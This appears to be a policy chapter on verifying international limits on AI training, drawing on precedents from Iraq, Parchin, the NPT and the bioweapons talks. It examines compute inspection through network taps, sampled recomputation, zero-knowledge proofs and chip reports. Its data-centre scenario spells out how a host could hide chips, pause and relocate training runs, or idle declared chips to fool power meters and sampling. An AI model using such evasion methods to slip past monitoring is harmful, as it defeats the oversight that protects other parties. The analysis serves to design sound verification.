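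The two sides first had to agree where the sites began and ended. A survey team toured all eight by helicopter, by car and on foot, measured their perimeters and took more than 523 photographs, according to a United Nations (1998) briefing. The inspectors then visited the sites between 26 March and 2 April. Twenty senior diplomats, whom Annan chose from governments' nominations, went with them, according to the United Nations (1998) report on the visits. The Arms Control Association counts 88 UNSCOM staff on the mission, while an Associated Press story in the Minnesota Daily reports 71 weapons experts.

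Iraq had weeks to prepare, so it did not need to cover much. The inspectors found that it had emptied the sites, and the sites outside Baghdad contained no documents or computers. Charles Duelfer, the American who led the experts, had said beforehand that he did not expect to find anything banned and had called the trip a "baseline mission". The visits did let the inspectors learn the layout of the compounds and judge whether the buildings could be used to store or produce weapons.

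The visits could not establish whether Iraq had kept weapons at the palaces, because inspectors would have found empty rooms whether Iraq had moved the weapons or never kept any there. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, so it was probably not hiding weapons there. The diplomats sometimes challenged the experts' work during the visits, and the experts complained in turn. Iraq also denied that the inspectors had a continuing right to return. In August it halted UNSCOM's disarmament work, according to UNSCOM's *Report of the Executive Chairman on the Activities of the Special Commission*. UNSCOM withdrew on 16 December and did no further work in the country, according to the United Nations.

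### Parchin, 2015

The IAEA suspected that Iran had put a large steel chamber in a building at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran, to test explosives for a nuclear weapon. Inspectors had visited other parts of Parchin in 2005, and in early 2012 they asked to see this building. Iran refused for more than three years. Satellite images from that period showed crews altering the building, removing soil, and laying asphalt.

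Iran agreed to allow access in 2015 as part of the diplomacy around its nuclear deal. Iranian technicians took swipe samples from surfaces inside the building with no IAEA inspector in the room, while the IAEA monitored the process. The agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, entered the building on 20 September and saw that it was empty and showed signs of recent renovation. He acknowledged that Iran had played a part in taking the samples, but said that the IAEA could vouch for their authenticity.

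The IAEA's final assessment, in December 2015, reported two particles of natural uranium that appeared to have been chemically processed. These were too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. The inspectors did not find the chamber, but they concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's statement that the building had stored chemicals for making explosives.

Critics reasonably objected that a suspect should not collect the evidence against itself, but the delay may have mattered more than who took the swabs. If cameras show a technician wiping the right surface and sealing the bag, inspectors can have some confidence in the sample. But they cannot recover evidence that years of building work have removed. The IAEA stated that Iran's activities at the site since 2012 had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened there.

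### A visit to a data centre

The data centre imagined earlier has 20,000 H100-equivalents in three halls, and an intelligence agency rents the 5,000 in the third. Suppose the agency also has 20 locked rooms. The government declares that they contain storage drives, network equipment and desks, but four of them hold 500 undeclared chips each. These 2,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days.

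Staff prepare for the visit by turning screens to the wall, wiping whiteboards, and taping over the names of customers and projects on the racks. They leave the serial numbers visible so that inspectors can tell if they are shown the same servers in more than one hall. For the same reason, the inspectors seal each hall when they finish counting its servers.

A typical server holds eight chips, so the agency's 5,000 chips should fill 625 servers. The inspectors count the servers and open a few at random to check that each holds eight.

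The inspectors then trace the cables to look for fast links between the agency's hall and the company's. They also look for thick bundles of optical fibre running into the locked rooms, since a room full of desks does not need hundreds of fibres. The host can cover the cable labels without affecting this check.

Power readings could also help inspectors detect the hidden chips. At about one kilowatt per chip, including cooling, the declared chips should draw about 20 megawatts, and the hidden ones would add two more. The operator would need to explain a reading of 22 megawatts, but it could avoid one by switching the hidden chips off for the day, or by leaving them running and idling 2,000 declared chips. Months of past readings would be harder to fake, but they would also show when the agency was busiest, so the agency would probably object to releasing them.

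The electrical equipment is harder to disguise. A room with 500 chips needs a supply of about 500 kilowatts, heavy cables, large circuit breakers and cooling pipes, all of which stay in place when the chips are off. An honest agency that did not want to open a room could show inspectors that only a small power supply leads into it. This is the kind of alternative evidence that the chemical convention requires, and it reveals almost nothing about the agency's work. None of these checks can establish what the declared chips compute.

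### Choosing rooms at random

Suppose the agency agrees to open three of the 20 locked rooms and lets the inspectors choose them by lot. The chance that all three are innocent is 16/20 × 15/19 × 14/18, or 49%. The inspectors therefore have a 51% chance of finding at least one room with hidden chips. In general, if k of N rooms are guilty and the inspectors open n, the chance of finding at least one is

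P = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

| Guilty rooms out of 20 | Open 3 | Open 5 | Open 10 | Open 3 on each of three visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 25% | 50% | 39% |
| 2 | 28% | 45% | 76% | 63% |
| 4 | 51% | 72% | 96% | 88% |

The last column assumes that every room goes back into the draw before each visit. If inspectors crossed off the rooms they had seen, they would do slightly better against a host that never moved anything, but a cheating host could move its chips into those rooms.

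Opening more rooms exposes more of the agency's legitimate secrets, which is the trade-off in Coe and Vaynman's model. An agency may tolerate opening three rooms but not ten. Repeat visits spread the exposure over time, and a cheating host risks being caught at each one.

If the host packed all 2,000 chips into one room, the chance of discovery on a three-room visit would fall from 51% to 15%. But that room would need two megawatts of power, and an inspector tracing the power cables would be more likely to notice it. Sampling and power checks therefore work better together than either does alone.

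Letting the host refuse a room lowers these odds far more. If the host may turn down one of the three rooms after the draw, the inspectors see hidden chips only when at least two of those rooms contain them, and the chance of that is about 9%.

The inspectors could treat the refusal itself as evidence of cheating, but honest hosts also refuse sometimes. Suppose the other side saw a 10% chance of cheating before the visit, an honest host refuses access to a room on one visit in ten, and a cheating host refuses whenever the inspectors draw a room containing evidence of cheating. A refusal then raises the estimated chance of cheating from 10% to about 36%. That would justify further questions, but few governments would abandon an agreement over it. A host can lower that estimate by offering good alternative evidence, so a duty to provide it is essential if hosts can refuse.

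### Why delay costs a violator so little

The percentages in the table also assume that the chips are still in the rooms when the inspectors arrive. Under the chemical convention's timetable, a host could have 12 hours' notice and then another 108 hours, five days in total, before it had to let anyone in. A secret cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about three days to reach 10^24 FLOP, so it could finish a forbidden run while the inspectors were still negotiating the boundary.

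A smaller cluster could pause its training run during an inspection. Developers regularly save the state of a run in case a machine fails, and they can stop the run in seconds and resume it later. For a model with 100 billion weights, the saved state might take up 1.6 terabytes, which a 25-gigabit-per-second link could send to another site in under ten minutes. If the operator of the 2,000 hidden chips stopped work on receiving notice and restarted when the inspectors left, it would lose at most eight and a half days, barring an extension, and the 15-day run would end in a little over three weeks.

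The chips are harder to move than the computing work they do. Two thousand chips fill 250 servers, which weigh roughly 30 tonnes in total. But the host need not start recording traffic at the gate until 12 hours after the inspectors land, so a full day can pass between the host receiving notice and the recording starting. A prepared crew could load several trucks in that time. The crew would leave behind empty racks and oversized power cables, and the inspectors would have to argue about what those meant, much as inspectors did over the empty palaces in Iraq.

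Chemical and nuclear inspectors can wait longer than AI inspectors because their evidence lasts. An underground nuclear explosion produces argon-37, a radioactive gas with a half-life of 35 days, some of which can seep to the surface for weeks. At Parchin, uranium particles survived even years of renovation. But a chip's working memory empties when the power goes off, and an operator can delete the logs.

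Shorter notice would make it harder to remove equipment by truck. The IAEA sometimes gives two hours, which is too little time to clear four rooms but more than enough to stop a program. To catch a forbidden workload, the parties would need instruments in place before anyone became suspicious, such as seals on the racks and monitors on the cables. Andersson Sundén and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their study of past treaties, and propose continuous monitoring with on-site visits as a backstop.

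The parties could also discourage delay by applying the switch-off rule in Scher and colleagues' draft from the moment of notice. A disputed room would then have no power until the inspectors had seen it or accepted other evidence, so a violator would lose computing time with every day of argument. An honest intelligence agency would lose computing time too, perhaps during a crisis, and a rival might request an inspection to cause that loss. The agency would therefore want a limit on the number of requests and some power supply that inspectors could not interrupt.

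## Checking AI work without disclosing models, code or data

Instruments that run all year would make it harder for a violator to avoid detection by stopping a forbidden program before inspectors arrive. They would also record everything a company or an agency does, so the host will want to know who can read the recordings. Engineers have designed ways to check such records without showing them to inspectors. By December 2026 several teams were building pilots, but no complete system had been publicly shown to withstand a determined government.

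### Claims and secrets

Besides the weights and the training method, a company has to protect the model's architecture (the number, size and arrangement of its layers), because a rival could copy it. The training data may include personal records that the company cannot lawfully pass on. Customer traffic, meaning the questions people send and the answers they receive, can be just as sensitive. For example, an intelligence agency's questions show what it is looking for.

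Inspectors need only enough information about models, code and data to check particular claims. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* breaks their task into four questions. Did the declared work happen as the operator says? Do the declared models, data and code comply with the rules? Does the declared work account for everything a known data centre did? Has anyone hidden a data centre?

The table lists claims that inspectors might check. The first three follow examples in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds verification equipment. The last comes from the proposals to cap training.

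| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Secrets in that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The cluster only served models and trained nothing | Sampled answers, an account of all chip time, signs that the weights never changed | Weights, customer traffic |
| The model it served is the approved one | A hash of the weights, reruns of sampled answers | Weights, architecture, customer traffic |
| Training followed the agreed code and data | The code, the data and saved states of the model | Training method, data, weights |
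| The run stayed below 10^24 FLOP | Chip numbers, hours of use, reruns of sampled steps | Architecture, training method, timing of the project |

### One check from start to finish

Suppose the company uses the 5,000 chips in the second hall of the data centre to answer customers' questions. It tells the inspectors that this cluster served an approved model and trained nothing.

The company has already registered a hash of the approved model's weights. While the cluster runs, the company logs every question and answer, the software version, the random numbers that influenced each answer, and which questions the chips processed together. Every few minutes it hashes the latest stretch of the log and sends the hash to the inspectors, so that it can't rewrite that stretch later without being detected. The company adds a secret random number to each stretch before hashing it. Otherwise an inspector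 could guess a short entry, hash the guess and check whether the hashes matched.

A network tap on the cables that leave the hall makes its own hashes of the traffic. The company's log has to match that traffic, so the company cannot invent a harmless one. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, a passive optical splitter gives the company a copy of everything the tap sends to the inspectors, so the company can confirm that they receive only hashes. The company has to store the original data for as long as the inspectors may ask for it.

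Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps between a data centre and the outside world would add less than 0.01% to the centre's upfront cost. That would be under $100,000 for a centre that cost $1 billion. Taps on the links between chips are harder to build because those links carry far more data.

The inspectors next choose stretches of the log at random. The company sends the original records and the model to a computer in a closed room, which first checks that their hashes match the earlier ones. It then runs the model on the questions in the records and compares its answers with the recorded ones. Only a pass or fail result leaves the room, and the operators erase the computer's memory afterwards.

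Even if a company is honest, a rerun may give a slightly different answer, because computers round numbers as they add them and the result can depend on the order of the additions. Cankaya and colleagues report that a rerun with the same hardware, software and grouping of questions can reproduce the answers bit for bit. They also point to software that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2026, which makes a large commercial model's results repeatable. If the closed room contains different chips, the inspectors have to tolerate small differences, and a cheating company could exploit that tolerance.

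Inspectors can check a training run in a similar way. They start from one saved state of the model, repeat the training steps that followed and compare the result with the next saved state. But this takes much more computing. Work that takes 10,000 chips a minute would take 64 chips in the closed room more than two and a half hours, even if the 64 chips worked as efficiently and had enough memory.

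### How many samples to take

If a share f of the segments in the log is false and the inspectors draw n of them at random, the chance that they draw at least one false segment is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the segments in a log are false, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one of them. This chance is about the same for a log of a million segments as for one of ten thousand. If each segment covers ten minutes of work on one server, a single equivalent server could rerun all 300 in 50 hours.

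In a very large cluster, a forbidden run could use much less than 1% of the capacity. About 80 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation can perform 10^24 FLOP in a year. The table shows how many samples inspectors would need for a 95% chance of catching such a run by the end of that year.

| Size of cluster (H100-equivalents) | Share of its work in the hidden run | Samples needed in the year |
|---|---|---|
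| 1,000 | 8% | 36 |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 373 |
| 100,000 | 0.08% | 3,744 |

Inspectors who wanted the same chance of catching the run within a month would have to take this many samples every month.

These figures assume that a rerun always exposes a false segment. If it did so only half the time, 300 samples would catch a cheater with 1% false segments about 78% of the time. Larger samples also produce more false alarms. If one honest segment in 10,000 failed by accident, 300 samples would produce a false alarm about 3% of the time, and 3,744 samples about 31% of the time. The parties would need to agree in advance to rerun a failed segment before anyone made an accusation.

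### Work that the samples miss

Even if every sample passes, the inspectors know only that the logged answers came from the approved model. The chips might have done other work between customers' questions. Cankaya and colleagues assume in one estimate that a busy chip produces 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, so the 5,000 chips could produce ten million a second. If the log accounted for only six million, the capacity of 2,000 chips would be unexplained, which is enough to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days. The tap at the edge of the hall makes it hard to send out the result, but it doesn't directly prevent the run.

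Power meters could help account for the missing time. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how much hidden work could fit within a given power reading. Inspectors can rerun declared work on their own hardware to measure how much energy it needs. They cannot do this for hidden work, because the cheater chooses its number format and data, and some formats need less energy per operation. If the reruns left the energy of the declared work uncertain by 5%, inspectors of a hall that draws five megawatts could not be sure what 250 kilowatts were used for. That could power about 250 chips, which would reach 10^24 FLOP in about four months.

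*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) concerns a finer measurement, the electric current flowing into individual chips. The data it cites include recordings from NVIDIA H200 chips in which episodes of training were hidden within work declared as serving customers. Researchers can use such recordings to test whether a sensor can detect the hidden training.

Sampling cannot detect work done on chips outside the monitored cluster, however many samples the inspectors take, because every sample comes from that cluster's log. They would learn nothing about the intelligence agency's 5,000 chips in the third hall if the agreement excluded them, or about a secret cluster in another city. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft describing a verification system, acknowledges this limitation and treats data centres unknown to the inspectors as a separate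 and largely political problem.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge for a ban on research. It cites an estimate that about half of the new methods in two leading models each took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Even if inspectors checked every declared cluster perfectly, some important research could therefore continue elsewhere.

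### What nuclear information barriers achieved

Nuclear inspectors have long had to check objects they are not allowed to see. Under New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, the host country opened the front end of a missile but kept a soft cover over the warheads, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes. Inspectors could count the shapes under the cover without learning how the warheads were designed.

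Counting objects does not show what they contain. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative, which developed ways to inspect material from dismantled weapons while keeping its shape and composition secret. Engineers planned to measure radiation from a closed container. A computer behind an information barrier would compare the readings with agreed thresholds to check whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than an agreed mass. Inspectors would see only lights indicating yes or no.

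The partners demonstrated prototypes and drafted a model agreement before the initiative ended in 2002. The work showed that a barrier could give a useful answer from a secret measurement. The two governments still had to decide to use the system, and neither then submitted secret weapon material for inspection with it.

The United Kingdom and Norway began working on the problem in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help it learn how to make them, so the barrier had to protect the weapon's design completely. In a 2009 exercise, Norwegians played the nuclear-armed hosts, and British officials played inspectors following the dismantling of a mock bomb that contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. The two countries also jointly built a barrier from fairly simple parts, so that each could examine its design.

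The host worries that such a device secretly stores or transmits the full measurement, while the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show a green light. If either side has unsupervised access to the device, the other can no longer trust it. One remedy is to build several identical units and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take home and dismantle. The host keeps the unit that has measured a real warhead.

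An AI check would be harder to secure this way. A radiation barrier can use a simple circuit for one fixed measurement, but a computer that reruns a modern model has billions of transistors and a lot of software. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of ways to check a chip's design and manufacture, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

They therefore try to avoid relying on any processor that both sides must trust. When their device needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two so that neither side controls the result. *If you can't trust then verify* describes a related idea, still at an early stage, called the Glass Perimeter, in which a splitter lets both sides see all the data leaving the building.

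*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* applies the same principle to the closed room. It proposes repeatedly recomputing results, cross-checking them and using physical monitoring. For example, each side could supply one computer, and the two computers would have to produce the same result. The two sides would then have to trust the walls, the cables and their own guards, which are easier to examine than a chip.

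### Three alternatives to recomputation

#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers it used. The company turns the AI model's arithmetic into a huge set of equations and commits to the values that solve them. The inspector's computer then tests the equations at random points. If the company has changed even one step, the test will almost certainly fail. The inspector learns that a model with the registered hash produced the answer, but nothing else about its weights, and the process doesn't require a closed room or trusted chip.

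The obstacle is that proofs are slow to produce. In 2026 cryptographers produced proofs for two small language models, GPT-2 and Gemma 3, at about 174 and 86 tokens a minute respectively. Checking a proof took less than four seconds. Dividing proof production among several machines raised the rate to 1,855 tokens a minute. By comparison, Cankaya and colleagues assume a rate equivalent to 120,000 tokens a minute for a single chip serving customers.

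Sampling would make the delay more tolerable. Proving 300 answers of 1,000 tokens each would take nearly three hours at the fastest of these rates. Proofs for frontier models, which are far larger, would take much longer. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats recomputation as plan A and predicts that zero-knowledge proofs will replace it if they become practical. Such proofs would still not show inspectors what the chips did the rest of the time.

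#### Reports from the chips

Some chips can already isolate a program from the computer's owner and use a key installed at the factory to sign a statement about the software they have loaded. Companies use this feature, known as confidential computing, to protect their data on rented machines. Under a treaty, chips could use the same feature to report that they had run only approved software.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that these reports need more research before governments can rely on them. Citing earlier sources, it adds that confidential computing on NVIDIA's H100 did not cover work spread over many chips. NVIDIA has since advertised protection across linked chips on its newer Blackwell hardware, but a frontier training run may use thousands of servers. The host also keeps the chips in its own building, where its engineers can spend months attacking them.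 And a Chinese inspector would have to trust an American manufacturer, which Beijing showed little willingness to do in the dispute over the H20.

Checking with a component on the circuit board might require less trust in the chip itself. *Compute verification might be a very significant part of coordination* describes a component that hashes the weights on their way to the chip and keeps a list of the hashes. A cluster that serves models loads the same few thousand sets of weights repeatedly, but training keeps changing the weights and would make the list grow quickly. The paper acknowledges that the proposal is imperfect, but it would help check a claim that a cluster did no training. NVIDIA might be able to add such a component to its Feynman chips, the generation after Rubin.

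#### Supervised review under Article IV(2)

The November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues relies on people to check AI work. Article IV(2) contains its rules, mentioned earlier, on supervised access and on written approval by American and Chinese inspectors for training runs above 10^22 FLOP. Before a run starts, the state must submit all the code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Staff of the agreement's technical body review the code and data either at the training site or through a secure system the body has approved. The site logs their access and guards against copying.

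The inspectors check that the code uses only methods on an approved list, but they may not remove data or storage devices. If the company does not show enough, the technical body can refuse the run. The body can also approve small changes in advance, so engineers do not have to stop for every adjustment.

These rules protect large files better than ideas, because an inspector can memorise a training trick but not a model's weights. But Article IV(2) lets the technical body demand saved copies of the model during training and at the end, so the weights could still leave the company. The technical body then shares information about the training run with the United States and China.

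States would lose less from such openness under this draft than in a race, because nobody may use methods outside the approved list or train above 10^24 FLOP. But a stolen secret would regain its value if the agreement collapsed, and each state would have to consider that before letting the inspectors in.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests a less revealing form of review, in which an AI system reads the company's code and reports only possible violations. The inspectors would need to know that the system saw all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

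| Method | What leaves the operator's control | What the inspectors must trust | Maturity in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled recomputation | Hashes, then a pass or fail | The closed room and the taps | Pilots under construction |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | A proof about one calculation | The mathematics and the checking software | Working for small models, too slow for large ones |
| Reports from chips | A signed statement about the software | The chip's maker and its resistance to tampering | Commercial for data protection, unready for treaties |
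| Review under Article IV(2) | Whatever inspectors remember, and copies of the model on request | The inspectors' skill and the completeness of the files | Needs little new technology, but exists only as a draft |

### Results from the prototypes

Amodo's pilot combines network taps with a method for checking a model's answers despite rounding differences, and runs on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. The firm is also working on packet hashing, power analysis and ways to prove that a computer has wiped its memory. Its account describes the equipment but gives no detection or error rates.

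The startup Lucid Computing operates a testbed for attacks on verification systems. According to its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the first version uses two servers with eight H100 chips each and tests three claims, including where the computing takes place. An independent team at the host institute tries to defeat the checks. Lucid does not see the test plan in advance, and before testing began, the partners agreed to publish the results even if the checks fail. This is a better test than a demonstration by the inventor. But the testbed has far fewer chips than the thousands in a frontier cluster, and the published account describes the plan and gives no results.

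Existing measurements cover only separate parts of such a system. Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation of their gateway processed about 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. They expect specialised equipment to close this gap, because others have built similar filters that run at full speed. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Rinberg and colleagues in which checks on a model's answers made smuggling data out through those answers more than 200 times slower but did not stop it.

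*Verifying International Agreements on AI* concluded in 2025 that opponents could probably get around both chip-based checks and external devices until engineers made substantial progress. It recommended combining these methods with whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, which need less preparation. The prototypes have not yet produced evidence to overturn that judgement.

### How harmless reports add up

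Even a perfect information barrier could reveal secrets through the timing and number of its answers. Daley made this point in August 2026, warning that bare compliance reports could reveal a laboratory's timetable. He also warned that records of available chips and outages may show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival can combine these records with outside evidence such as power consumption, publications and supply-chain movements.

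More frequent and detailed reports can reveal much more. One pass-or-fail result a month for the whole third hall carries at most 12 bits of information a year, while one every ten minutes for each of its 625 servers could carry almost 33 million. If the agency's servers were idle on most nights but busy before military operations, frequent activity reports might warn a rival of the next operation. But a monthly report could arrive weeks after 10,000 chips had finished a forbidden run. The agency could avoid revealing when its chips were busy by sending reports of the same form at fixed times, as long as their contents did not vary with its workload.

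Daley thinks this problem can make itself worse. A state that fears such inferences supplies less data. Its rival is then less sure that the state is complying, and opponents of the agreement cite the uncertainty to demand more access. More access makes the first state more afraid of spying. Better analysis may help inspectors find violations, but it also lets them infer more from the same data.

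Daley's remedy is a requirement he calls filterability. The inspected side must be able to verify what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. A promise to ignore everything else would not be enough. Before the agreement begins, a technical body should test how much information each instrument leaks when inspectors query it repeatedly or combine its outputs with other data. Daley cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but he says it does not establish filterability for a whole agreement that faces a hostile state.

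The optical splitter in the design by Cankaya and colleagues meets part of this demand, because the host can keep a copy of everything that leaves through the monitored line, but the host cannot use it to confirm that a foreign government later deletes its copy. Records are safer if they stay at the inspected site under seals from both sides and only the results leave. Even then, the host cannot control what a rival learns from satellites or spies.

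Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more optimistic, arguing that new tools could make AI rules credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. Daley considers it conjecture that monitoring frontier computing could meet his requirement against a state. They disagree partly about what counts as exposure. Cryptography can limit what a single proof reveals, but governments must decide how much disclosure they can tolerate from years of reports.

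### The case for whole-lab inspection

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that countries need not wait for such technology. It proposes whole-lab inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could enter offices and data centres, question employees, and read, but not change, messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. AI agents would help them search this material for possible violations.

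Choussat and Khoja argue that much of the necessary monitoring already exists, because most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of their experiments. Inspectors would need new equipment less than permission to read these records. They could also check compliance with rules that counting chips cannot verify, such as a limit on how long AI agents may do research without supervision. To find hidden projects, they would compare the chips at declared sites with the records of the few companies that make and sell chips.

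Choussat and Khoja accept that the inspectors would see trade secrets, but think this would change little. Employees move between companies, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on internal message boards. Foreign governments can bribe staff or break into networks. A country that raced ahead would soon lose its secrets to its rival anyway.

This is a serious argument about companies, but it understates how much inspection would add. A spy may obtain a single document, late, and not know whether it is complete. An inspector with access to the whole code repository could see which ideas worked, which failed and how they fit together. The American memo about industrial-scale copying of models also suggests that the US government still considers these secrets worth protecting. Companies might accept losing secrets more easily if an agreement prevented both sides from using them to race.

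The argument is much weaker for military work, which Choussat and Khoja do not discuss. Armed forces and intelligence agencies screen their staff, isolate their most secret networks and rarely publish their methods. Some secrets still leak, but inspection would add far more leakage there than at a company whose employees regularly join competitors.

The harm to a state would also be different, because training a better model could not repair it. A company whose training method was stolen might lose several months of its lead. An intelligence agency's logs could expose an informant, and an enemy could learn from an army's logs which targets the army's AI system fails to recognise.

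Choussat and Khoja cite the American and Russian inspectors who entered military bases to count warheads under New START. Those visits are a good precedent for letting a rival into a military building but a poor one for letting it read the files there, because the warheads stayed covered while the inspectors counted them.

Whole-lab inspection could still work at companies that do some military business if they kept the classified projects on separate computers with separate staff. The inspectors would have to rely on chip counts, sealed connections or recomputation to check the classified projects. But the same engineers may work on both classified and civilian projects, and a message about a civilian model may mention a military customer. Someone would have to remove such messages before the inspectors saw them, and the inspectors would have to trust that person not to remove evidence of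 a violation.

### The biological-weapons protocol of 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but has no inspectorate. From 1995 to 2001 its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. Many of the declared sites would have been vaccine plants, drug factories and defence laboratories.

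Drug companies worried that visitors under the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention would discover their production methods or take samples of valuable microbes. A few living cells can be enough to grow a company's production strain, much as a copy of the weights is enough to run an AI model. The draft let hosts limit what visitors saw, but the United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that it would not make violations easier to detect and would put national-security and confidential business information at risk. The negotiations collapsed, and the convention still has no standing verification system.

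Besides confidentiality, Daley lists disputes over biodefence and export controls as causes. Biology is also hard to inspect because the same fermenter can make vaccines or weapons. But the episode shows that limits on access may not satisfy an industry, and that they give critics a reason to call inspections useless. An AI agreement with strong protection for trade secrets could face both objections.

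American chemical manufacturers, by contrast, supported ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though inspectors would visit their plants. They had taken part in the negotiations and in trial inspections, which gave them a chance to find out which secrets a visit would expose and to suggest protections before governments settled the text.

Some AI developers have shown a similar interest. Choussat and Khoja report that more than a thousand employees of leading companies asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. Supporting the development of such tools does not mean agreeing to admit foreign inspectors. Trial inspections at those companies, with their own engineers trying to protect the secrets, would show how much of that support remained when inspectors asked for access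 to logs.

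## When exemptions make equal rules discriminatory

An inspection agreement can discriminate in three ways. It can set different rules for different states, as the NPT does. It can set one rule for all states that only powerful ones can use to escape inspection. Or officials can apply an equal rule strictly to weak states and gently to strong ones. An AI agreement could avoid setting different rules, since a cap on training runs can apply to whoever owns the chips. But it could still contain exemptions that only a frontier state can use, and inspectors could still fail to visit those states.

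### Unequal rules, benefits and enforcement

Under the NPT, a non-nuclear-weapon state can never join the group with lighter duties. A uniform AI regime would have no such group, and a state would face more inspections if it bought chips and fewer if it sold them.

A neutrally worded exemption can still benefit states unequally. A military exclusion, for example, is worthless to a party with no military computing. States also differ in how well they can monitor exempt sites. When inspectors are kept out, other states have to rely on satellites, intercepted signals and informants. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten treaty clauses that forbid interference with such national monitoring, all in two-party treaties. The United States and China could monitor each other's exempt sites this way, but most other members of an AI agreement could not monitor either country's.

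Enforcement is unequal when nobody dares to use a rule against a strong state. States tend not to request challenge inspections of a violator with a great-power patron, and the United States and China are great powers themselves. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would make this problem worse. A challenge inspection would need the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. A country without a seat would have to grant access within 24 hours of the council calling for an inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, the accused state has no vote.

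The draft also contains some plainly unequal rules, even though its limits on chips and training are the same for everyone. A Brazilian laboratory would need American and Chinese approval for any training run above 10^22 FLOP, while Brazil would have no say over an American run. The agreement's technical body must also give the United States and China everything it learns, unfiltered, but has no such duty to other members.

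Scher and colleagues defend this structure as reflecting who leads in AI, and add that the council could admit more members. Their argument explains why the two powers might sign, but it gives a third country less reason to, especially if its companies compete with American and Chinese ones.

### What West Germany, Italy and Japan objected to

Governments made much the same complaint about nuclear inspections in the 1960s. President Lyndon Johnson said in February 1967 that the NPT must be "equitable as between the nuclear and the nonnuclear-weapon powers". But the drafts under discussion required only the non-nuclear states to accept inspection, and the Soviet Union refused to allow inspectors on its own territory.

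Goldschmidt writes in *The Negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* that West Germany, Japan and Italy were prepared to forgo nuclear weapons if they kept complete freedom in civilian nuclear work. They feared for their industries because a German or Japanese reactor builder, unlike an American one, would have to admit foreign inspectors, who might pass its methods to a competitor.

A declassified history released by the U.S. Department of State records the three governments' objections. In September 1967 the West German ambassador to NATO called the latest Soviet draft discriminatory. A senior Italian official, Roberto Gaja, told the Americans that Italy's constitution forbade treaties that imposed obligations without an adequate return. He also worried that France, which had nuclear weapons and would escape inspection, would draw nuclear investment away from its neighbours. Japanese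 officials said their industry feared espionage.

These governments also wanted fewer inspections for themselves. West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries already had Euratom inspectors, and hoped that the IAEA would mostly check Euratom's work. The American negotiator Adrian Fisher concluded from a West German note of November 1967 that Bonn seemed to want no IAEA inspectors in the Euratom area. A government with that aim had a reason to complain about unfairness, though its complaints may still have been sincere.

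### Johnson's offer of December 1967

On 2 December 1967 Johnson announced that the United States would accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities except "those with direct national security significance". Britain made a similar promise two days later. As Goldschmidt explains, the two countries were offering to run the same risk of industrial espionage as everyone else.

The idea had already helped win over Canada. In September its representative at NATO had said that, because the Soviet Union would never accept inspection, Canada would reconsider its objections to unequal safeguards if the United States and Britain publicly opened their peaceful facilities. When Johnson made the offer, Italy's president welcomed it at once. Willy Brandt, then West Germany's foreign minister, called it "a significant step in the direction of equality and mutuality of controls".

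Despite the praise, at NATO four days after the speech, West Germany still asked for an assurance that safeguards would be reciprocal and non-discriminatory, and Italy could not support any of the three drafts under discussion. The State Department history records that Japan welcomed the offer but was not entirely satisfied, and wanted a general review of the IAEA's methods. German officials disagreed about the risk of espionage. An Australian diplomatic cable, *Cablegram from Mission to the United Nations to Department of External Affairs*, records one of them contradicting an ambassador who had called worries about it a dead issue. West Germany stayed undecided for months after the negotiations ended, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*.

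The offer therefore improved the mood but did not win consent on its own. The industrial states also obtained Article IV of the treaty, which protects their right to every kind of peaceful nuclear work. Goldschmidt considers that clause crucial for West Germany, Japan and Italy. On the day the treaty took effect in 1970, West Germany signed an agreement with Britain and the Netherlands to enrich uranium.

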